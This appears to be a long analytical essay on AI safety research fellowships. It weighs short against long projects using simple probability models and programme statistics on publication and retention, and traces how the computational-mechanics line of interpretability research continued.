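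The model can include this. With a two-year median, the long project has a 50% chance of being unfinished when AI arrives. If an unfinished long project keeps about 38% of its value on average, and an unfinished short project keeps none, the break-even value returns to 8. How much value survives depends on the notes the fellow leaves. Ines's poster reports that her probe fails in a third model, but an AI researcher, or the next fellow, would get further with a record of every explanation she had ruled out.

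Nikola Jurkovic replied to Nesov that AI researchers will take up a direction only if the people in charge of them want it or defer to the AI, so a direction that the leaders of AI companies don't respect would probably not be pursued. John Wentworth disagreed, arguing that outsiders can direct the AI themselves as long as at least one leading company sells access to something close to its best model. Lucas Teixeira countered that the companies control the computing power and would use more of it for their own research. Thane Ruthenis added that they might withdraw public access once their models became very useful for cyberwarfare. If Jurkovic and Teixeira are right, a researcher with an unfinished agenda also needs to win support for it inside the companies, and a fellow has little time for that in twelve weeks.

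Another commenter, Charbel-Raphaël, thought short timelines probably make long-horizon research about ten times less useful. Deep theory takes time away from testing current systems and from policy work, and a flawed theory might mislead future AI researchers. Charbel-Raphaël also suspected motivated reasoning, since theorists would welcome an argument that their work still matters.

The factor of ten was a guess, and how reasonable it is depends on the project's length. In the break-even model, a two-year project loses nine-tenths of its expected value only if the median arrival is about seven months away. A ten-year project loses that much with a median of three years. The guess is therefore plausible for the decades-long agendas Nesov had in mind, but on most forecasts it is much too pessimistic for a two-year project. As for bias, researchers who prefer quick projects have just as much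 reason to welcome short timelines.

### Ord's case for long bets

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, thinks it is a mistake to plan around a single date. His essay *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026) gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% range from three years to a hundred. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, a prominent believer in short timelines, had an 80% range from 2027 to beyond 2050 for AI that matches top experts at almost everything. Ord once thought there was no time to write another book, because a book needs about five years to have an impact. He now considers that argument weaker than it seemed, because he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at only about one in five.

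In a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord rejects the advice to take on only work that yields results quickly. The risk that AI comes first might reduce a five-year project's expected value by a fifth or even half, but Ord thinks that 10 or 100 times the impact would easily make up for that. Ord adds that people dread feeling like a "chump" when AI makes years of work obsolete, but that this feeling does not show they made the wrong decision.

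Ten times the impact is enough if the comparison is with everything else the person could do in those five years, but well short of enough if it is with a single three-month project. Five years have room for 20 three-month projects. By the formula above, a five-year project has to be worth about 22 of them if the chance of AI arriving in that time is 20%, and about 28 if it is 50%.

Some of Ord's examples may meet that standard. In 2009, Ord and Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to charity. More than 10,000 people have since joined. Organisations like this can have very large effects because each member may recruit others, though successful organisations are easier to remember than ones that closed. Ord also lists foundational research and doctorates among the things whose benefits come slowly, but it is harder to see why a single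 line of experiments would grow in the same way.

Ord proposes that the field as a whole cover every plausible date for AI's arrival while each person specialises. Someone who can achieve something now should keep at it, and someone with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years should not give it up because AI might come first. Ord suspects that professionals in the field may already be betting too heavily on an early arrival, but isn't sure, because it is hard to see everything the field is working on. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* similarly advises individuals that how well a particular doctorate suits them can easily matter more than the median forecast. But newcomers also need someone to pay them, and a fellow who expects AI in 2040 and has a good five-year project can't begin it if every post on offer ends after twelve weeks.

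## What is the case for short projects?

Few funders would pay someone with no research experience to spend five years on an untested idea. Supporters of short projects see them as a cheap way for a newcomer to find out, within three months, whether research suits her and whether her idea works. She may also leave with a paper to show employers, and her mentor, whose time is scarce, can then take on someone else.

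### Finding the right people

Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, uses short projects to select the fellows he mentors at MATS. *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)* (2025) asked applicants to spend about 12 hours on a research problem of their choice. About 32 of them would join a paid five-week online phase, which ended with a two-week research sprint in pairs. About eight would go on to twelve weeks in Berkeley, chosen largely for their work in the sprint. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) announced the same five-week phase for the next round.

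Nanda says he wants the most promising people, who may not look best on paper. In one cohort, five of his eight fellows had almost no experience with interpretability. The five weeks also helped people who didn't continue afterward. Five found other MATS mentors as a result, and Nanda helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprints.

Short projects also help applicants find out whether they want to do the work. A reader of Nanda's guide *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (2025) asked how long to spend choosing a field before learning its basics. Nanda replied that a weekend on a small project probably teaches people more about whether they want to do the work than a lot of reading does. He added that trying things helps less with judging which research would make AI safer. A fellow can therefore learn that she enjoys interpretability without learning whether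 it is worth ten years of work.

Short projects also spread mentors' time across more people. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that 95% of surveyed mentors said taking on one more scholar would take time away from their own projects. Nanda meets each pair of fellows for an hour and a half a week, so four pairs take six hours. Over two years, Nanda could spend those six hours a week on the same eight people, or on 64 people in back-to-back twelve-week terms.

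Seeing 64 people is especially valuable if a few of them matter far more than the rest, and MATS believes that most of its impact comes from its most promising applicants. But if so, a mentor who finds an exceptional person also has a reason to keep working with them.

A finished project can serve as a credential, and Nanda calls public research the best one a newcomer can have. His typical fellow publishes at least one paper as joint first author at a leading machine learning conference. But these fellows have already passed two rounds of selection, so their record doesn't show what an average newcomer would achieve in twelve weeks.

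### Finding the right ideas

Nanda advises beginners to do projects much shorter than three months. He suggests starting with a few weeks of projects that last one to five days each, then working in sprints of one or two weeks and dropping the project after each sprint unless it looks truly promising. In *My Research Process* (2025), a post on the attitudes researchers need, he recommends asking how to find out as fast as possible whether a direction is doomed. He thinks bad choices do beginners little harm because most of the value of their early work is in what they learn.

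His team at Google DeepMind tries to follow a similar rule. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says the team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is working, and to drop it if there is no sign that it is. The team learned this partly from spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, tools that break a neural network's internal activity into parts that people may be able to interpret. The researchers wanted to know whether the method could make any internal state of a model interpretable, but felt they had learned little about this in the first six months. They had been measuring how accurately the tools reconstructed a model's activity, and nobody knew what level of accuracy would be good enough.

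The researchers learned more once they tested the tools on specific tasks. For example, they predicted that probes built on sparse autoencoders would work better on unfamiliar data, but this turned out to be mostly false. This supports testing ideas early, but it also shows that researchers can learn very little in six months if they measure the wrong thing.

Nanda expects the sprints to lead eventually to a longer project, and he warns that people who switch all the time without exploring anything properly will learn nothing. His advice therefore supports short tests at the start of a research line much more than it supports a series of unrelated three-month projects.

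### Two years and one good idea in ten

Suppose a researcher has 24 months, one idea in ten is good, and she can always tell whether an idea is good after three months of work. She wants to spend at least 12 months on a good one.

If she picks an idea at random and commits to it for the whole period, her chance is 10%.

She could instead try ideas in turn and stay with the first good one. Her fifth attempt begins after 12 months, which leaves exactly 12, so she has to find a good idea within five attempts. The chance that all five are bad is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so she has about a 41% chance of success.

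In the third case, she does eight projects and has to leave each after three months. The chance that at least one of the eight ideas is good is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. But she can never spend 12 months on any of them, so her chance of success is zero.

| What she does | Works on a good idea at some point | Spends at least 12 months on one | Average months on good ideas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commits to one idea untested | 10% | 10% | 2.4 |
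| Tries ideas, stays with the first good one | 57% | 41% | 8.6 |
| Does eight separate projects | 57% | 0% | 2.4 |

Testing ideas increases her time on good ones only if she can stay with a good idea once she finds it. As the last column shows, eight separate projects give her the same average time on good ideas as committing blindly, a tenth of her 24 months. Her results could still help someone else if she writes them down and another researcher has the time and money to pursue the good idea.

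Real fellowships fall between the second and third rows. MATS reports that more than 80% of fellows who apply for its 6 to 12 month extension get it. A fellow whose first idea is good needs nine more months to reach 12 months, so the shortest extension would leave her three months short.

The tests in this example might not need to take three months. If two weeks were enough to recognise a good idea, the researcher could try 27 ideas and still have a year left, which would raise her chance of finding a good one to 94%. Even if two-week tests caught only one good idea in five, her chance would be 42%, about the same as with perfect three-month tests. These figures assume that she can start each new idea without preparation. Ines needed 120 hours of preparation before her first experiment, so two-week tests make sense mainly for ideas that use tools the researcher already knows.

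### Can three months reveal a good idea?

Now suppose the researcher has only a 50% chance of recognising a good idea after three months, and drops it if she doesn't. Each attempt then has a 5% chance of success instead of 10%, and her chance of spending a year on a good idea falls from 41% to about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵).

She would do slightly better with six-month tests if they never missed a good idea. She would have time for only three attempts, but her chance would be 27%. If three-month tests caught fewer than about one good idea in five, she would do better to pick an idea at random and stay with it for two years.

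Tests can also make bad ideas look good. Nanda estimates that at least half of papers are basically useless because their authors weren't sceptical enough. If a three-month test always identified a good idea but also made one bad idea in ten look good, the researcher would sometimes settle on a bad one, and her chance of finding a good one would fall from 41% to 34%.

Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability, writes in *Research Taste Exercises* that testing whether an idea is good often takes months, so researchers get only a few pieces of feedback a year on their ability to choose problems. Nanda says in a later post in his series, also called *My Research Process* (2025), that this feedback can take months or even years, so he advises beginners to prefer projects with quicker feedback. This is sensible for learning, but if every newcomer follows it, the ideas that take longest to judge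 will be tested least.

Nanda wrote the series for interpretability researchers, but in its opening post, *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025), he hopes it will help in any empirical science with short feedback loops, "and possibly even beyond that". Its usefulness is most doubtful for theoretical work. Dovetail's fellows spent most of their three months learning the background to agent foundations, and a test that ends at that point gives some evidence about the fellow but almost none about the idea. yams, Jones and colleagues, writing for MATS about what kinds of researcher the field needs, similarly say that Connectors usually have to absorb several ways of thinking about a problem before they produce useful work.

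A commenter on the Google DeepMind team's post took the objection further, asking readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them, and then considering only plans that would work within ten years. The team had already acknowledged that strict time limits may sacrifice breakthroughs, and it thinks some researchers should follow their curiosity. But it expects that too many already do so because they enjoy it.

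The team also points out that researchers can set a time limit on an approach without giving up the problem. If an approach hasn't worked after two weeks, they can try another. Someone who works this way on one problem for two years has a research line. This is a good answer where a problem has many possible approaches and each can fail quickly. It helps less with work such as designing new AI architectures, where the team itself says the time limit should be longer. It also doesn't help a fellow whose next placement is on a different problem.

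### Leaving the long view to mentors

Supporters can reply that a fellow with only three months to judge an idea can rely on a mentor who has watched similar ideas succeed and fail for years. Nanda describes his main role as lending fellows his "research taste", the judgement needed to choose a problem or recognise a dead end. A mentor who already has this taste can apply it quickly, so an hour and a half a week with him can improve a project a great deal.

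In the example, a mentor who could raise the share of good ideas from one in ten to three in ten would raise the researcher's chance of spending a year on a good idea from 41% to 83%. Someone who committed to one of those ideas without testing it would have a 30% chance, up from 10%. The mentor's advice would help a great deal under either plan, but a researcher who has to leave after three months would still have no chance of spending a year on a good idea.

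The mentor might continue the idea after the fellow leaves, or give it to the next fellow, as the mentors behind some lasting research lines have done. This requires mentors to keep mentoring and to stay interested in the idea. Only 7 of the 23 mentors in MATS's winter 2023–24 programme had mentored there before, so many fellows had a mentor with no earlier MATS fellows' work to build on. The low number partly reflects new mentors joining, and people who stop mentoring may well continue their research elsewhere. Nanda has mentored for years, but he told applicants in 2025 that his interests had changed a fair bit, and his team has moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. A mentor's long view may be the reason a fellow's line of research ends, and sometimes ending it is the right decision.

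### When the purpose is training

MATS can also be defended as a training programme. It describes itself as a way to train researchers and founders, and it can succeed at that even if all its projects end, just as a medical school can train good doctors even though its students don't keep their first patients.

The winter 2023–24 retrospective lists depth in a specialist field, breadth across AI safety, and taste as the qualities MATS tries to develop. Its definition of taste includes knowing "when to cease or pivot a line of research", so dropping a weak idea can count as a success by that standard.

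The mentors in that programme thought that 77% of the 56 scholars they assessed could write a first-author paper for a top conference, and that 41% could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team. The mentors had just spent months with the scholars, but their predictions don't show how the scholars would have done without the programme. When asked what they would have done that winter without MATS, 24% of scholars said independent alignment research with no mentor, and 21% said a job at a technology company outside alignment. For most of these people, the alternative to a short project was probably not a long one with good supervision.

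MATS also chooses mentors to form a "diverse portfolio of research bets", so that the programme can still contribute if some agendas turn out to be unworkable. As in the 24-month example, though, such a portfolio achieves its full value only if someone puts more time and money into the bets that succeed. MATS can do some of this by inviting mentors back and extending fellowships, but much of it depends on employers and other funders.

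The case for short projects as training is strongest for skills that people can practise many times in twelve weeks, such as running experiments and writing up results. It is weaker for judging which problems deserve years of work, since a fellow often leaves before she can tell whether she chose well. The scholars' ratings of their own progress loosely fit this pattern. On ten-point scales, they reported average improvements of 1.9 points in breadth, 1.5 in technical depth and about 1.4 in taste. Mentors could help former fellows get better at choosing problems by telling them, a year or two after the programme, what became of their questions and whether they had been worth asking.

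## How often are projects finished, and do alumni carry them on?

About 69% of MATS fellows from the four cohorts between winter 2023–24 and summer 2025 had at least one publication by May 2026. MATS compiled the data from its own tracker of alumni publications while redesigning its admissions. *Do application features predict post-program publications?* (MATS, 2026) gives the counts below, with each fellow listed only under the last phase they took part in.

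| Cohort | Left after the main phase | Of whom published | Stayed for an extension | Of whom published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winter 2023–24 | 26 | 14 (54%) | 25 | 19 (76%) |
| Summer 2024 | 42 | 26 (62%) | 33 | 31 (94%) |
| Winter 2024–25 | 27 | 19 (70%) | 46 | 37 (80%) |
| Summer 2025 | 21 | 10 (48%) | 75 | 47 (63%) |
| All four | 116 | 69 (59%) | 179 | 134 (75%) |

In every cohort, fellows who stayed for an extension were more likely to publish, by 10 to 32 percentage points. They had more time to write, but MATS had also selected them. For the spring 2024 extension, it accepted 36 of 50 applicants based on their mentors' endorsements, their research plans and whether they had found funding. People with promising results were more likely to get in, and many of them would probably have published without the extension. MATS could estimate the effect of the extra time by comparing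 applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out. It rejected only 14 applicants for that extension, so it would have to pool several cohorts.

Publication rates also depend heavily on when they are measured. In the next cohort, winter 2025–26, only 12 of 87 fellows had a publication by May 2026, but they had only about six months to produce one. The rate for summer 2025 will probably rise too.

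The share of projects that end in a paper may be lower than the share of fellows who publish. Around the start of 2026, MATS counted 446 fellows and more than 150 papers, or about one paper for every three fellows. If four fellows start four projects, drop three and write up the last one together, every fellow has published but only one of the four projects is finished. The tracker also records whether a fellow published, not whether the paper came from the fellowship project, so a fellow who abandoned her project and later published a paper on something else would still count.

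The winter 2023–24 mentors thought 77% of their scholars could write a top-conference paper. More than two years later, the tracker showed at least one publication of any kind for 33 of the 51 fellows listed under that cohort, or 65%. But the mentors were judging ability, and some able people take jobs that leave no time for papers.

### What fellows had after ten weeks

MATS looked more closely at the 36 fellows on its spring 2024 extension, which ran from 1 April to 25 July. Sixteen of them answered a survey towards the end, and 18 answered questions roughly five months later.

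Almost all had wanted the extension so they could continue their research. They generally felt that ten weeks had given them momentum but left them far from publishable results. Many said the extension was often the only part of the programme in which they produced work outsiders could assess. They were evenly split on whether their output fell short of, met or exceeded their original goals.

Among people whom MATS had chosen to continue, about 75% finished their research and published it in some form, such as a conference paper, a blog post or a codebase. This is close to a project completion rate, but it leaves out the 27 members of the 63-person winter cohort who did not continue.

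MATS gives two conflicting figures for how many fellows had a peer-reviewed paper. In the report's summary, 57% of those who had published had work accepted at a conference, which implies about 43% of all fellows (0.57 × 0.75). In the body, 57% of the whole cohort had a peer-reviewed paper. The summary may be correct. If 14 of the 18 later respondents had published (78%), and eight of those 14 had a paper accepted, the acceptance share would be 57%, whereas no whole number of people out of 16 or 18 comes to 57%. This is only a guess, because MATS gives the percentages as approximate.

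Five months after the extension, 11 of the 18 respondents (61%) were working full-time on AI safety, four (22%) were doing some safety-related work and three (17%) had no job. Another 18 fellows didn't respond, so the true share working full-time on AI safety could be anywhere from 31%, if none of them were, to 81%, if all of them were.

The jobs people found affected whether they could continue their projects. Six respondents were doing independent research and four were in doctoral programmes, where they might have been able to choose their own questions. Many had hoped to join a safety organisation or a leading AI company. MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a leading company and succeeded, although one person took a technical job outside safety at such a company. At least 60% of those surveyed at the end of the extension were unsure about their career direction,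 including which research agendas were most promising. An unsure fellow may drop a good question just because the first employer to make an offer works on something else.

### Completion in other programmes

The publication rate Anthropic reports for its fellows has fallen. While recruiting fellows in the weeks before January 2026, Anthropic reported that over 80% of previous fellows had produced papers. Its figure for published fellowship work as of autumn 2026 is over 65%.

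A lower overall publication rate doesn't necessarily mean later fellows did worse. Suppose 80 of 100 earlier fellows have published, and 50 of 100 recent ones have done so while the rest are still writing. The combined rate would be 65%, even though the recent fellows could still catch up. The wording also changed, from producing papers to publishing work. Anthropic could show what happened by reporting each cohort's rate at the same point, such as a year after its fellowship ended.

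The completion rate for PIBBSS's summer 2024 fellowship depends on whether talks count as results. Of the 12 projects PIBBSS lists, five (42%) had led to a paper, an accepted conference abstract, a forum post or a published draft by the time it wrote up the cohort. Nearly every fellow had also given a recorded talk, so counting talks would bring the rate close to 100%. One of the 12 projects belonged to a journalist who spent the fellowship learning about AI safety for future articles and was not trying to produce a research result. PIBBSS expected several more projects to reach publication.

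According to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*, most of its projects lead to published papers or preprints with mentees as co-authors. SPAR gives no number there. If this holds for the 137 projects on its spring 2026 list, that round should eventually produce at least 69 papers or preprints. An outsider could check this using the published project list.

AI Safety Camp's projects are harder to sort into finished and unfinished. In the tenth edition, from January to April 2025, one team submitted a paper on how language models use punctuation. A team of 23 reported intermediate results on how models predict a series of numbers, and planned to continue. A third got stuck while training an interpretability tool and instead proposed how someone could test its hypothesis. AI Safety Camp published summaries of all three projects, so they are all complete under a generous definition, but two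 of the teams left work that they or someone else would have to finish.

### How many alumni stay in the field?

In early and mid-2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) responded. Of these, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control and 29% were doing alignment research independently, so 78% had stayed in the field. Since joining MATS, 68% of respondents had published alignment research, most often as a post on the forum LessWrong.

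The missing 54% could change the retention rate a great deal. If a share r of alumni respond and a share p of the respondents are still in the field, the true rate lies between

rp and rp + (1 − r).

With a response rate of r = 0.46 and a share p = 0.78 of respondents who stayed, the true rate could be anywhere from 36% to 90%. The lower figure assumes that all nonrespondents have left, and the upper figure assumes that they have all stayed. Neither extreme is likely. If nonrespondents were half as likely as respondents to have stayed, the true rate would be about 57%.

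We might expect a difference in that direction because people who have left a field have less interest in a survey about it, and people whose careers are going well may enjoy reporting on them. But someone with a demanding job in AI safety may be too busy to reply.

MATS recognised the problem and said in the discussion below the survey that it was separately looking up where each former fellow worked, which was usually public. This avoids some of the bias, because someone who ignores a survey may still have a website or an employer that lists its staff. The newer retention rates are accurate only if MATS managed to trace most alumni.

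In a mid-2026 mailing, MATS said that 80% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working directly in AI safety or security. MATS also advertises a rate of 75%, which covers alumni who graduated before 2026. If MATS counted the same kinds of jobs both times and few people changed jobs in between, the rate for 2025 graduates must have been below 75%. Some of them may have been looking for their first job.

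A later MATS survey shows how misleading self-reported data can be. MATS received 123 responses in the third quarter of 2025 and analysed 106 of them. Added together, the cohort counts in its results table put 95% of those 106 at AI safety organisations and 81% at leading AI companies, so at least three-quarters would have to belong to both categories. The written findings give a different range for safety organisations, 50 to 80% or more. The employment figures are therefore unusable without the original answers. MATS also warns that respondents were mostly engaged, successful alumni.

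In that survey, 33% of the 18 respondents whose last phase was the summer 2025 extension reported a publication. By May 2026, the tracker listed a publication for 63% of the 75 fellows in that group. The samples differ, but the rise is consistent with papers taking several months to appear.

Looking up alumni helps when few of them answer a survey, as happened with AI Safety Camp. In January 2024, Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin of Arb Research published an assessment that the camp's organisers had commissioned. Only 24 former participants, about 10% of the total, answered their survey, and 17 of them had a job or side project in AI safety. Because the other 90% didn't respond, the true share could be anywhere from 7% to 97%. Holton and Yagudin also traced 101 participants from three online editions and found that 66% had written something about AI or AI safety, including forum posts. That figure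 doesn't depend on who chose to respond, though it doesn't show that these people were still in the field.

Even a perfectly measured retention rate would include people who would have worked on AI safety anyway. Of the 101 participants Arb traced, 21 had published on AI after the camp but not before it. After excluding people who already had research experience in AI or a related field, Arb was left with eight who had plausibly changed careers because of the camp. Retention also doesn't measure whether a program helps people become competent sooner. Ryan Kidd replied that this is a large part of MATS's impact, and that many of the people it helps this way would have entered the field without it.

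### Do fellows go from one fellowship to the next?

Around the start of 2026, an analyst published a dataset of 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes, including MATS, GovAI, ERA, Pivotal and PIBBSS. The analyst used LinkedIn profiles to find which other fellowships they had done. Of these fellows, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other. Eighty had done one before the fellowship in question and 72 (11.1%) had done one afterwards, so at least 13 had done one before and one after.

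In the dataset, 20.2% of ERA fellows went on to another fellowship, compared with 6.9% of MATS fellows. MATS fellows were more likely to have done one beforehand, at 15.1%. Some people seem to use ERA as a step towards other fellowships, while MATS more often comes near the end of the sequence.

The analyst also estimated that about 80% of alumni still worked in AI safety, but called this only a rough indication. The estimate combined data extracted by AI tools with the analyst's own judgements about which jobs counted.

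A commenter objected that the dataset covered only 218 of the 446 alumni that MATS claimed. The missing alumni might have become senior enough to stop listing the fellowship, but the commenter thought it more likely that they had left AI safety and stopped listing it because their new employers would not recognise it. If 80% of the 218 were still in the field, the true rate for all 446 could be anywhere from 39% to 90%. The range for the 2024 survey is almost the same because it also covers slightly less than half of the alumni.

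Two biases would make the repeat rate look lower than it is. The dataset includes people who were still doing a fellowship and so had not had the chance to start another, and fellows may leave less prestigious programmes off their profiles.

Having more than 10% of people do another fellowship did not seem very efficient to the analyst. Another commenter, who had found that about 10% of each MATS cohort had already done MATS, compared this to students taking internships in several fields or companies before they graduate. That is a fair defence if the fellow is still working out which research suits her, but less convincing if she already knows and applies again because no other post will pay for her research. In the MATS extension survey, a few fellows wondered whether doing MATS again was their best realistic option. A third commenter asked how many people return mainly for the money and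 would be better served by a grant.

Doing two fellowships can be a way to stay with one question. One person wrote on Arb's post that they had spent four months preparing for AI safety work and doing an AI Safety Camp project, then joined MATS and its extension, then worked independently for about a year, with funding for another eight and a half months. That is long enough for a research line, whether or not it began with the camp project. The LinkedIn dataset doesn't include research topics, so it doesn't show whether people used a second fellowship to continue their research or to start on a new topic.

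Even if everyone who did a later fellowship used it to continue an earlier project, they would make up only about 11% of the people in the dataset. Unless the undercount is very large, most continuation must happen through extensions, jobs, doctorates, grants or other people taking up the work.

### Does any figure measure line continuation?

The main figures measure other things, and none of these programmes has published what share of its projects had a question or method that someone was still working on years later.

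| Source and date | People covered | Result | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATS tracker, May 2026 | 295 fellows from four cohorts | 69% | Whether a fellow has published |
| MATS extension study, 2024 | 16–18 of 36 fellows | About 75% | Project completion |
| Anthropic, autumn 2026 | More than 200 fellows | Over 65% | Published fellowship work |
| MATS alumni survey, 2024 | 72 respondents | 78% | Field retention |
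| LinkedIn dataset, about 2026 | Up to 647 fellows | About 80% | Field retention |
| Pivotal, late 2025 | Recent fellows | About 70% | Uptake of extensions |

The share of fellows who take extensions comes closest to measuring whether projects are carried on, since fellows usually spend the extra months on the same project. But a fellow may use an extension only to finish the paper they had planned from the start.

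More than half of the respondents to the MATS extension follow-up were still doing research, independently or in a doctoral programme. MATS did not report whether they were working on the same questions. The follow-up took place about five months after the extension, when some fellows might still have been finishing papers they had begun at MATS.

In the 2024 alumni survey, one respondent was in the first year of graduate school at Oxford, continuing research that had emerged from MATS. Another had returned to a doctorate at Imperial College London and was trying to turn an idea from the programme into a doctoral project. A third had been in productive discussion with the same mentor for almost two years. These answers show that fellows can continue a line of research, but MATS selected them as examples, so they don't show how common this is.

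One former fellow, who had about ten project ideas, worried about the opposite outcome, in which they would write up a result, collect some votes on a forum and then find it had "slipped into oblivion". They planned to start with the quicker, more tractable ideas, especially those that interacted with other people's work. This is a reasonable way to make a short project last, because someone else already has a reason to use the result, but it may lead people to neglect questions that nobody else is studying yet.

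Programmes report other encouraging signs. SPAR tells mentors that many past mentors have invited mentees back for further projects or hired them. AI Safety Camp aims to form collaborations that outlast a single edition, and its alumni have founded ten organisations. After the tenth camp, three members of a theory team were still meeting regularly. A new organisation can fund a research line for years, but its founders may have chosen a different question from the one they studied at the camp.

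Arb found that follow-on projects from AI Safety Camp had attracted about $600,000 in outside grants. The median initial grant was $20,000, though some projects received more than $100,000. Arb also estimated that one of the field's main funds paid about $80,000 a year per researcher. At that rate, the median initial grant would pay one person for three months, about the length of another project cycle.

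Some continuation goes unrecorded, even by the people doing it. In its study of the extension, MATS describes new fellows who were extending an earlier fellow's research without knowing who that person was. An early introduction could have saved them several weeks of a ten-week programme, so although the research line survived, they lost much of the benefit of working on an existing one. MATS thought research managers could make such introductions among the fellows they managed, but that it would be harder across whole cohorts. It considered building better records of past and current projects, and expected mentors to point fellows to related work.

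### Measuring continuation from later papers

In its study of AI Safety Camp, Arb looked for people who had become researchers by searching for publications after the camp, excluding the camp project and any follow-on work from it. A study of whether research lines continue would count that follow-on work instead. It would require much of the same searching, since a researcher has to identify follow-on papers before excluding them.

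Before searching for later work, the researcher should write down each fellowship project's question and method from its final poster or report. A researcher who has already seen a later paper may describe the old project in terms that make the paper look like its successor.

To find follow-up work by people other than the fellow, the researcher can check papers that cite the project, later papers by the mentor, and projects that reuse the code. If the project produced no paper, they can ask the fellow and mentor what became of the question.

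A later study should count as continuing a project if it uses the project's findings and either tries to answer the same question or develops the same method. A citation alone isn't enough, because many papers cite earlier work only as background. Ines's project, in which a probe failed in a third model for unknown reasons, illustrates which studies would count.

| What happens later | How to classify it |
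| --- | --- |
| Ines turns her poster into a conference paper | Project completion |
| She tests AI systems for cyberattack skills | Field retention |
| She studies how another model does arithmetic | Field retention, on the same broad topic |
| A different team cites her probe in a list of related work | None of the three |
| The next fellow finds out why the third model was different | Line continuation by a successor |
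| A different team fixes the probe and tests it on newer models | Line continuation by others |

The count also needs a rule about timing, because a paper that appears six months after the programme may describe experiments from week eight. Counting only studies that began after the fellow's last funded phase would exclude these delayed write-ups. Publication dates are easier to find than start dates, so a simpler rule could ignore papers published in the first year after that phase, though it would miss some quick follow-ups.

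Two people should classify each project independently, because "the same question" leaves room for judgement. Their raw agreement rate can be misleading, because some agreement happens by chance. If they agree on 85% of projects and each thinks that 20% continued, chance alone would produce agreement on 0.2² + 0.8², or 68%. Their agreement beyond chance is then only (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 53%, of the maximum possible. They would need to tighten the definition before relying on the result.

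Leaving out unpublished projects would distort the answer. Suppose 70 of 100 projects led to a paper, and a search finds that 14 of those 70 continued, so the rate looks like 20%. The researcher then contacts the people behind the other 30 and learns what happened to 15 of them, three of which continued. Of all 100 projects, 17 are now known to have continued and 15 remain unknown, so the true rate is between 17% and 32%. Publishing that range would be more honest than leaving out the missing projects.

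MATS already has much of the data for such a study, since its tracker links fellows to their later papers. Someone would have to describe each fellowship project and judge which papers build on it. But the four cohorts in the table at the start of this section might be too small to settle the dispute over project length. A study would need about 290 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between continuation rates of 20% and 30%. Those cohorts include 295 fellows, some of whom shared projects, and all of them would be in the short-project group. Programmes would have to pool their records to get enough projects of both lengths.

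## Which research lines outlived the fellowship where they began?

Three lines of research on the inner workings of AI models passed through fellowships in 2023 and 2024 and were still producing papers in 2026. The ideas came from physics, mathematics and an AI start-up, and none of the lines began as a fellow's three-month project. The fellowships supplied people, contacts and some of the support.

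### Computational mechanics

Computational mechanics is a theory from physics about what an observer has to keep track of to predict a process as well as possible. Paul Riechers had worked on it since his doctorate. Adam Shai, a neuroscientist, had admired it for years without finding a use for it. In AXRP's *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics* (2024), both recall conversations with Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a doctoral student who thought the theory could help make AI safe, an idea that at first sounded crazy to Riechers.

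Shai began the project on a Lightspeed Grant and continued it as a PIBBSS affiliate, according to the April 2024 forum post *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. PIBBSS, which also ran a three-month summer fellowship, had launched its affiliate programme that January to support sustained research. Riechers spent part of the project at MATS. People had warned that the programme might be too junior, but Riechers needed colleagues who understood machine learning and found them there.

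The two researchers therefore arrived with an established theory and years of experience. PIBBSS co-founder Nora Ammann is proud to have supported them, but notes in the comments on *Why I funded PIBBSS* that their ideas were "already relatively mature".

Their first experiment tested a prediction about transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. In a paper with the same title as the forum post, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) generated strings of symbols from a simple machine with three hidden states. An observer who sees only the symbols can't be sure which state the machine is in, but can give each state a probability and update them all after every symbol. Since the three probabilities add up to one, the observer can plot them as a point in a triangle. For this machine, the theory predicts that the points form a fractal.

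The researchers trained a small transformer to predict the next symbol, then looked for the triangle in its internal activity, 64 numbers at each position. A linear projection of those numbers reproduced the fractal. The pattern disappeared when the researchers shuffled which point belonged to which string, so the projection wasn't just forcing the data into the expected shape.

The paper left open how a transformer updates these probabilities and how a model could fit them into its limited internal space when the data are as complicated as human language. Later papers examined both questions.

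In *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025), Mateusz Piotrowski found that attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in a text, carries out a restricted version of belief updating. Shai was by then a supervisor and handed this next question to Piotrowski, a fellow, who had time to answer it because of a MATS extension. The foundation Open Philanthropy supported Piotrowski during the extension, and the acknowledgements list it with MATS, PIBBSS and others that helped make the project possible.

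*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) addressed the problem of limited space. If the data come from five independent machines with three hidden states each, tracking every combination of states takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, but tracking each machine separately takes only 5 × 2 = 10. In an experiment with the same two dimension counts, the transformers ended up using about 10 dimensions, even when they were large enough to use all 242. Tracking the machines separately loses information when they depend on each other in ways the symbols don't reveal, but the models still tended to start by tracking them separately.

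In *Beliefs in feedback* (November 2026), Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues extended this result to agents that respond to each other. They also tested whether a model uses these internal beliefs. When they replaced its belief about one agent with one from a different string, its predictions moved about 98% of the way to what the theory required, although this didn't work for every process they tried. Two of the paper's four authors had worked on the February paper, but neither Shai nor Riechers was one of the four, so other people can now continue this line of research.

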